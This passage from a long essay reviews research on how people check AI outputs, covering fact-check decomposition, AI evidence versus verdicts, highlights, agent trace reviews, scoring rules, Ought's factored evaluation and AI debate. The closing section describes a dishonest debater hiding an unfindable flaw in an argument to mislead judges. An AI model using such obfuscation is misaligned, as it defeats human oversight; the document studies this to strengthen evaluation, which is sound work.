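The researchers also tried an automatic version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reduced the questions and answers to short statements that a web search could check. A program based on the fact-checking system SAFE labeled each statement as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude used the labels to choose an answer. This did no better than asking a model the original question directly. People's tiredness and distraction can't explain this failure. The researchers report only the final result, so the fault could lie in the splitting, the searching or the combining.

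### Evidence or a verdict

Researchers at Google DeepMind had more success when they showed people less. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model to check sentences from replies by the chatbot Gemini. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave it a verdict. It then combined the verdicts by the weakest-link rule. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct labels.

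The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual participants working without it. The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the model was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and unaided people did better. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the model's output or none of it. The table shows three of the groups.

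| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in the row.) Search results and quotes together were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy even more where the AI was right, but lowered it so much where the AI was wrong that the overall gain was not significant. This is a clear case of overreliance, since the same people would have done better on those sentences with no help.

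The quotes probably did no harm because they came word for word from web pages. If the model misread a good source, the evaluator could still read the quote correctly, whereas a verdict would give her no source text to interpret for herself. When participants saw the model's claims and reasoning without its verdicts, they showed no clear overreliance, but no significant overall gain either.

Participants who could earn a bonus for accuracy still did significantly worse when shown the AI's reasoning and verdicts on sentences it had misjudged.

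Practice changed the results more. In a later round, many participants had become better at fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing participants the full output, including the model's stated confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Evidence may mostly help people who are not yet good at finding it, so a test on beginners could be misleading about what helps experienced evaluators.

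The best overall result, 91.3% accuracy, came from dividing the sentences between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict where it was confident and had several people with search results and quotes vote on the rest. However, they chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the method might do less well on new ones.

### Faster checks that miss more

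Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked answers against a source. They gave each of 162 members of the public 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered matters such as where a study took place and what it found, and 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

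| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, which makes the explanations look like a bargain. The last row shows what they cost. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and c is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

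accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanations, c is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. People who read the explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which almost made up for the wrong answers they accepted. They were just as confident as the other groups.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against those anyway. They also told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer, but the same model wrote both the answer and the explanation. An AI asked to look for mistakes might well have been more useful.

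When an answer was a list or a summary, participants did best with the full article, although the advantage over three paragraphs was not significant. Checking a summary may require information from throughout the article, which three paragraphs may not include.

Even an ordinary explanation can mislead people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

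| What came with the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers even though participants opened at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of that benefit.

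Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations had such contradictions, which arose by accident, so these explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

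### What a highlight seems to say

Highlights may seem safer than an explanation because they leave the output's words unchanged. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had language models highlight the key facts in a question, then use matching colors wherever the answer relied on them. They had 63 students each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

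| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The students varied a lot, so the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance. The loss on wrong answers is about three times as large and much harder to attribute to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, highlights improve accuracy once more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 90% are right, people with highlights would judge 81.5% of answers correctly, and people without them 78.2%. But someone who accepted every answer unread would be correct 90% of the time. Evaluators are there to catch wrong answers, and people with highlights accept 45% of those, compared with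 28% for people without.

In an invented example, a problem describes 12 boxes with 8 pencils in each, and the answer says there are 12 + 8 = 20 pencils. The 12 and the 8 are highlighted because they come from the question, but the plus sign, which is the mistake, is not. A reader who checks the answer by matching the colors will find no error.

Text that an AI leaves unhighlighted can also look as if someone has already checked it, so an evaluator may skim it. Similarly, when a teacher marks three sentences in an essay, the student reasonably assumes that the teacher read the others and found nothing wrong. In this study, though, a highlight meant only that a fact came from the question, and the lack of one did not indicate whether the text was right.

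We can't tell from these results which words the students skipped. The highlights may simply have made the answers look more careful. Either way, the students needed to know what the highlights meant and what not to infer from unhighlighted text.

### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching several websites and comparing prices. It usually leaves a record of those steps, which can be too long to read in full. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

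In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary linked to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified wrong outputs 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong output often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan looks the same whether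 or not the agent carried out each step correctly.

The last study compared the original display with a new one that combined the specification with a highlighted version of the full record. Participants made 48 judgments with each display, and their accuracy was 77.1% with the new one and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgments. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, and that the only difference was that they rejected two fewer correct outputs with the new one.

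They did work faster when they caught an error, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed one, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With 12 participants, both differences are uncertain.

The specification put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record, so a wrong record led to a wrong check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. Participants also tended to check things with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and miss errors in other parts of the task.

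The list of assumptions was more promising. Participants praised it because it showed choices the agent had made without asking, such as which breed of dog to look up. Some wanted more of this kind of information, including where the agent had searched without finding anything.

### Whether the breakdown points at the error

A breakdown directs the evaluator's attention, which helps only if it sends her toward the error. Suppose that an output contains one mistake and that she would find it half the time by herself. With a list from an AI, she studies the listed parts closely and finds 90% of the mistakes there, but she skims everything else and finds only 20%. If the list includes the mistaken part with probability f, her chance of catching the mistake is

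0.9f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.7f.

This is better than 50% only if f is above about 43%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a list can make each check more careful and still make the evaluator worse at finding mistakes.

A list of suggested checks should be judged by how often it points to the error when there is one. A model might write excellent lists for its correct answers and useless ones for its wrong answers, because the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer can also affect the list. If the mistake in the clinic memo is to treat a test that detects 90% of cases as right about 90% of positive results, the model's list will probably include checking the 90% figure but not calculating how many healthy patients the test would flag.

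In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the sub-questions. In Irons and colleagues' study, one model wrote both the answers and the explanations. In the study of agents, the check marks came from the agent's own record. None of these experiments compared help from the same model with help from a different one, so they can't show how much of the trouble came from shared mistakes. Using a different model for the help would be a sensible precaution, but that model may have learned the same misconception.

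Some researchers are working on highlights that mark doubtful text. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to estimate how uncertain a language model is about each phrase it writes. In their example, a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901, but she won the physics prize in 1903. The program should flag the date but not the words "Polish physicist". Such a highlight seems much more useful to an evaluator than one on a correctly copied fact.

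However, the program learned what counts as uncertain from the models' own repeated answers. A phrase counts as uncertain if many of the other answers don't support it. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, the date will look certain and get no highlight. An evaluator who trusts the highlights would then be especially likely to miss the error.

For now, it seems safest to show the evaluator evidence without a verdict and let her reach her own judgment before she sees the AI's. A display could also label unchecked text so that she doesn't assume it passed. Developers could test these measures by planting errors in the parts that the AI leaves unmarked, then counting how many people catch them with and without its help.

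## Combining verdicts on the parts

The verdict on a whole output can depend on the rule used to combine the verdicts on its parts, as it did for the clinic memo. The main rules are based on different assumptions about how the parts make up the whole.

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Every part counts equally | The parts matter equally, and good ones make up for bad ones |
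| Weighted sum | Each part counts according to a set weight | Good parts make up for bad ones at a fixed rate |
| Weakest link | One rejected part sinks the whole | Every part is necessary, and verdicts on parts are nearly always right |
| Gates before scoring | The output must pass a few checks before it can earn points | A few parts are necessary, and the rest can make up for one another |

An average suits the question of how much of a biography is true, which FActScore measures. The weakest-link rule suits a list of foods safe for someone with an allergy, because a single wrong entry makes the list dangerous.

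A weighted sum can imitate the weakest-link rule if the weights are uneven enough. Suppose an output makes 20 claims and needs a score of 80% to pass. If 19 of the claims have a weight of 1, the remaining claim needs a weight of about 5 for an error in it alone to fail the output. The evaluator must also know beforehand which claim deserves that weight.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a claim either way. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a weakest-link rule with three labels. If the evidence refutes any part, the whole is refuted. If it refutes none but leaves some part uncertain, the whole is uncertain. Otherwise the whole is supported. (Elsewhere the paper describes its rule as a majority vote, which would let two supported parts outvote a refuted one.)

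### Twenty claims and an imperfect evaluator

Suppose an evaluator checks all 20 claims in an output. She wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones, and her mistakes on different claims are independent. Under the weakest-link rule, she accepts a faultless output only if she accepts every claim. The chance of that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so she rejects about 64% of faultless outputs.

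If one claim is false, she accepts the output only if she misses that claim and accepts the other 19. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 8%, so she rejects about 92% of such outputs. That 92% includes the 80% of outputs where she catches the false claim and another 12% where she misses it but rejects a true one. In the 12%, her verdict on the output is right by luck, and anyone who acts on her reasons will change a true claim and leave the false one in place.

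A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an output contains an error. If half the outputs she sees are faultless and half contain one false claim, 59% of those she rejects contain an error. An acceptance is more informative, since 17% of the outputs she accepts contain an error.

The rule also gets harsher as the list gets longer:

| Claims in the output | Faultless outputs rejected | Outputs with one false claim rejected |
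|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 84% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% |

The same text could face any of these odds, depending on how finely someone cuts it. To reject fewer than 10% of faultless 20-claim outputs, she would have to wrongly reject only about one true claim in 200. (If her mistakes tend to occur together, like the correlated errors in estimates, she will reject fewer faultless outputs than the table shows.)

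Averaging avoids these rejections, but a single error barely lowers the score. Even if she judges every claim correctly, an output with one fatal error scores 95%. With her actual error rates, faultless outputs average 95% and those with one false claim average about 91%. Her mistakes alone typically shift a faultless output's score by about 5 points, so she can't reliably tell the two kinds apart.

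A better remedy may be to recheck each rejected claim. If a second evaluator with the same error rates does this independently, and a claim fails only if both reject it, they will reject about 5% of faultless outputs and 66% of outputs with one false claim. A faultless output needs only one extra check on average. Whether rechecking is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad output than to reject a good one.

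Some automatic systems soften the weakest-link rule instead. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses a checker that scores each claim between 0 and 1. Taking the lowest score would let one mistake by the checker decide the verdict on the whole text, so the paper uses the harmonic mean (the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/score). A text passes if the result is above 0.5.

This rule becomes more lenient toward a single doubtful claim as the list grows. If two claims score 0.95 and a third scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25 and the text fails. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 20 / (19/0.95 + 1/0.1), or 0.67, and the text passes.

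### How splitting changes the weights

Splitting a criterion can raise its share of a weighted sum, as it did with the cost of running a car. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave too much weight to the objectives that were broken down in more detail. This happened with several methods of setting weights, though the effect was somewhat smaller with methods that used holistic judgments.

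*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models one explanation, which is that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Suppose an evaluator thinks accuracy should count for 60% of a report's score, and sourcing and clarity for 20% each, but she moves only halfway from equal weights toward these figures. With three lines in the rubric, accuracy gets 47% and clarity gets 27%. If someone splits clarity into grammar, tone and layout, the equal starting share falls from 33% to 20% per line. Clarity then gets 40% in total and accuracy drops to 40%, even though her view of how much each should count hasn't changed.

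The bias may not hold for every individual. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups don't describe how any one person sets weights. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute sometimes lowered its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mainly reflect which attributes they rank higher, not how much more they care about them.

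### Averaging within questions

Rubrics for long reports can have dozens of lines, so if each line gets equal points, the number of lines on each topic could easily decide the score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *RubricAtlas* by averaging in stages. They drew up 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints for Chinese financial research, grouped them under the results a report should deliver, and then grouped those results under 921 questions.

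A result's score is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes. A question's score is the average of its results' scores, and the report's score is a weighted average of its questions' scores. Adding checkpoints to a result therefore doesn't increase its weight in the report's score.

One question is what advantage an oil and gas producer has over comparable firms and whether it can last. One of its three required results is a comparison with named competitors. If the report compares the firm with an industry average instead, that result gets zero, even if the report passes its checkpoints. If the other two results get full marks, the report scores 67% for the question.

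Averaging in stages only partly solves the splitting problem, because splitting one question into two still roughly doubles its weight. Wang and colleagues also gave twice as much weight to questions that fewer expert reports address, reasoning that these show more analytical depth. The score measures only whether an analysis is present, not whether it is correct.

An average makes sense here partly because the verdicts are noisy. The first author judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the verdicts of two machine judges, and agreed with one on 74% of them and with the other on 72%. The machine judges agreed more closely with each other (a kappa of 0.71) than with the author (0.49 and 0.43). Each type of report has about 80 checkpoints on average, so the weakest-link rule would reject almost every report.

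### Gates before scoring

In *FinReportBench*, Tang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed 75 AI-written reports to three senior financial professionals, who gave every report the lowest possible score, although the prose was generally fluent. The professionals first checked whether a report was fit to deliver, then whether it was recognizable as institutional research, and only then looked at the details. An ordinary weighted sum would let good details make up for failures at the earlier stages.

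The benchmark's scoring follows the professionals' order. Four checks test whether the document is visible, readable, continuous and unbroken, and failing any required check sets the total to zero. Otherwise the total is

S = 100 × (g₁ + (S₁/100) × g₂) / (d₁ + d₂).

Here g₁ and d₁ are the points earned and available for looking like institutional research, g₂ and d₂ are the points earned and available for the details, and S₁ is the percentage of the available points in the first group that the report earned.

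Suppose the first group is worth 20 points and the details 80. A simple sum would give 90 to a report that earns 10 points on the first group and all 80 on the details. Under this formula, it gets 10 + 0.5 × 80, or 50. In the actual results, the best of nine models, MiniMax M2.7, averaged 40.0% on the first group and 46.6% on the details, but its total was only 22.6.

Using only a few gates also limits the damage from wrong verdicts. An evaluator who wrongly fails 5% of good parts would reject 19% of good outputs with four gates, but 64% if all 20 parts were gates. Evaluators should also make fewer mistakes on checks such as whether a document is readable than on most claims.

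However, these gates check form, and a report can look exactly like a bank's research but rest on a wrong calculation. The clinic memo needs a gate that checks whether its conclusion follows from the figures.

### Older tests with machine judges

Researchers have mostly used machine judges to test whether splitting improves the final verdict, so the results apply to people only by analogy. There is good reason to expect a benefit because, as *CREDENCE* explains, support for a claim's true parts can obscure the evidence against a false part.

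*MiniCheck* (2024) tested whether splitting claims into separate facts makes checking more accurate, and found little benefit. It used ten datasets made up mostly of AI-written claims, which typically contained two to four facts. The split version accepted a claim only if the source supported every fact. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost, from $107 to $212. For seven smaller checkers, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting may still help a system find the right evidence, which this test mostly supplied.

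Hu and colleagues compared whole texts with three ways of splitting them, again using balanced accuracy. They found that the effect of splitting depended on the checker and the text.

| Text | Checker | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
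| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

They explain this as a trade-off. Let A be the checker's accuracy without noise, e the chance that a search for evidence spoils the verdict on the whole text, and E the chance that bad cuts or searches spoil the verdict after splitting. The gain from splitting is then

A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 3% and E is 10%. Without noise, splitting would raise a weak checker's accuracy from 60% on wholes to 80% on parts. With noise, the rise is from 58% to 72%. For a strong checker, splitting would raise accuracy only from 90% to 93% without noise, and with noise it lowers accuracy from 87% to 84%.

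Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of parts, though they didn't measure the noise directly. For single sentences, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

Some of the harm came from splitting the answers badly, which can be fixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, FActScore's splitting method gave the lowest accuracy on the ChatGPT answers, 57.9%. When a model first looked for errors in the list of claims and revised it, accuracy rose to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for whole answers. The harmonic mean may also have caused some of the losses, but Hu and colleagues didn't compare it with other rules for combining verdicts.

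### Evidence for each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, may have found why earlier results conflicted. They split 399 complicated claims, posted on Twitter during breaking news, into 1,169 smaller ones. People labeled each small claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims with different kinds of help.

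| What the model saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

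Only the combination of correct verdicts and matched evidence gave a statistically significant gain over judging the whole claim. Repeating all the evidence for every part seriously hurt results when the verdicts were unreliable. The last two rows appear to come from a smaller set of claims, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. On MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset with neither verdicts on the parts nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

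The model's best score was surprisingly low, at 0.627, even though it had the right verdict on every part and the sentences that justified each verdict. Combining the parts was evidently hard in itself. About a third of the parts were unverified, so the verdicts often didn't settle whether the whole claim was true. Akhter and colleagues let the model combine the verdicts and left fixed rules, such as the weakest-link rule, for later work.

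They also argue that an "unverified" verdict does less damage than a wrong one. A smaller, specially trained model labeled 35% of the parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen, and was much worse at judging parts overall. Its verdicts still led to a similar final score with matched evidence, 0.584 compared with 0.596. This support is weak because the smaller model's results varied a lot between runs. It also caught only 4% of the false parts, compared with Qwen's 31%, so labeling this many parts unverified would be dangerous if the aim were to find errors.

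This suggests showing human evaluators the relevant passage next to each claim instead of attaching the whole source to the list. But people chose the passages in this study, and an automated system could leave out the sentence the evaluator needs.

Splitting may also help less as models reason more. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) checked claims about numbers with a model that produced several lines of reasoning for each. Adding sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some of the questions led the model toward side issues. The lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of the claim, so the sub-questions had little to add.

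### Wrong answers and incomplete answers

A judge can also split the wrong text. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* gave machine judges an answer and a reference answer and asked whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Some judges assessed the answer as a whole, some split it into claims, and others split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each piece. The table shows the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on 400 answers from each dataset.

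| Dataset | Holistic | Answer split | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| QAMPARI | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| ASQA | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |

Across four judges, judging the answer as a whole beat splitting it into parts by 7 to 16 points on ASQA and 2 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, splitting was ahead by up to 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the judges.

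The reversal makes sense given what was wrong with the bad answers. In TruthfulQA, they were mostly common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, so checking each claim exposed them. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the bad answers contained only half of the reference's answers. Every claim in them could be true, so checking those claims wouldn't reveal what was missing. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, but 87% when it split the reference.

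The holistic instructions mentioned completeness but the main instructions for splitting the answer did not, which may have given holistic judging an unfair advantage. In a smaller test, asking the judge to consider completeness while it split the answer didn't close the gap.

The standard for a good answer matters more. The paper's author relabeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine that had originally been labeled incomplete. One of the nine gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but not the date it was passed. Measured against the author's labels, each of three judges got one or two more answers right by splitting the answer than by judging it as a whole, and splitting the reference came last. Sixty answers are too few to establish a new ranking, but they show how a judge can look worse only because the standard is stricter than the user needs.

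A human evaluator often has no reference answer to split into parts. She could still list what a good answer should cover before reading the output, but her list will be only as complete as her knowledge.

### Adding part scores to an overall verdict

A judge can combine a direct verdict with rubric scores. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people with doctoral-level expertise compare pairs of AI answers to research questions. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly which answer was better, agreed with them about 71% of the time. When the researchers added rubric scores to its direct verdict, agreement rose to 74%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the experts' 84%.

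For the combined score, the judge compared the two answers twice, once in each order, and the preferred answer got 4 points each time. Each answer also got 0 to 4 points on each of up to eight rubric items, so the comparisons were worth at most 8 points and the rubric up to 32. If the judge preferred answer A both times but answer B scored 9 points higher on the rubric, B won.

The rubrics drew partly on published survey articles, so they may have helped by giving the judge knowledge it lacked, not by making judgment easier through splitting. When an evaluator with a weaker rubric finds that her overall preference conflicts with its total, she might do better to look at the answers again. If she prefers A overall and the rubric favors B, either she has missed something on the rubric or the rubric omits something in the answers, and she can't tell which from the total.

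## Checking an argument step by step

The clinic memo's figures are right, but its conclusion is wrong, because only about 8% of positive results come from patients who have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the test flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy.

An evaluator won't find this error by looking up each figure. She can't judge the conclusion alone either, because the same sentence would be true in a clinic where half the patients had the disease. A positive result there would be right 90% of the time. She has to judge the step from the figures to the conclusion separately.

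Separating the step also lets different people check different parts of the argument. Someone at the clinic can confirm how common the disease is without knowing any statistics, and a statistician can check the step without seeing the clinic's records. But if an evaluator believes that a test detecting 90% of cases must be right about 90% of positive results, they will approve the step no matter how clearly it is presented.

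*Debate update* (Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes a similar problem that arose when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together implied something false. The rules made the honest debater pick one claim to dispute, even though none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better given the claims so far, so that the honest debater could dispute the implication itself.

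### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Factored cognition is the idea that a group of people can do complicated thinking even if each of them sees only a small piece of the problem. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a small tree of evidence for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the largest trees, subclaims supported the claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

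Each judge saw one step, without ever seeing the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. For the top step, judges estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, and for a lower step, how likely the subclaim was given the quotes. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined the steps using the weakest-link rule.

They collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed 49 trees, each in three versions.

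| Version | What a judge saw | Judgments | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The claim alone | 826 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | The claim with quotes | 344 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | One step of the full tree | 1,552 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 because they include two trees that the rest of the analysis left out.)

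Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so 0.69 is a modest improvement. That figure also depends on two settings that the researchers chose separately for each depth after seeing the data: which percentile of the judges' ratings to use as a step's rating, and how high that rating had to be.

At depth 2, they used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. Nearly every judge could therefore reject a claim alone, since one rating well below 23% on any step was enough, and each tree had about 32 ratings. Accuracy falls to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which seems just as reasonable, and to 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%.

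The settings matter this much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. Ought doesn't claim that depth 2 did better than depth 1, and the gap between them is only about two trees.

### What the judges could not see

To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined the errors at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. Nine false claims had passed. (With the 12 true claims that failed, this implies an accuracy of 0.57, slightly below the published 0.59.)

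In eight of the nine, the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seem to support the false claim because they mention the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could use only quotes from the review, so they couldn't state that evidence was missing.

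Other quotes misled because they were taken out of context. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotes that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal was limited to 200.

Half of the 12 true claims that failed depended on indirect or ambiguous evidence. One review describes a decent woman who meets one small cruelty after another, such as a stranger in a bar giving away the plot of her book. No single quote from the passage shows much about whether the film is good, but the passage as a whole is clearly favorable. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

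More careful judges might have noticed the gap in the argument about China, since they had all the information they needed. Being more careful would not have helped with the activists or the woman in the bar, because the judges never saw the relevant text. For the same reason, if each person sees only one step, no one can notice that two distant passages contradict each other.

The experiment also didn't compare step-by-step checking with reading the whole argument and giving a single verdict, which is the comparison that matters most to an evaluator. The judges at depth 0 saw only the claim, so they were guessing about a review they had not read. The rise in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.69 suggests that judges do better with some evidence than with none, but it doesn't show whether splitting the argument helped. A person who read the review might well have done better than either group, since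 that was how the experts arrived at the correct answers.

Ought lists several other weaknesses. Its own staff wrote both the claims and the trees, and they looked for claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Many participants also judged more than one step of the same tree. Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. At the time, the researchers still hoped to show that deeper trees give better verdicts. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and that there seemed to have been no updates since.

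### Errors that nobody can find

Ought's trees had about four steps each, but an AI's argument may have thousands, too many for anyone to check. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers. One system challenges a claim in the other's argument, and they argue about that claim in more detail. The dispute narrows until a person can settle what remains.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The argument moves to what a software library does, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

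Checking a debater's argument step by step works only if the opponent can find the error. In their debates on physics, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick calculation shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two statements: it has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. At least one must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which part of a range contained a factor could find the factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

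The judge might spot the dishonest argument in this example, because the honest one is much simpler. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano show two honest ones that each contain around 30 statements, even with less than half of the argument written out. Where the debaters stopped splitting the arguments, their largest disagreement was over whether a statement was almost 100% certain or only 96% certain.

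Small differences in the probability of each step matter in a long argument. An argument with 30 independent steps is 74% likely to be right if each step is 99% likely to be right, but only 29% likely if each is 96% likely. The judge would need to distinguish 99% from 96% at each step, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

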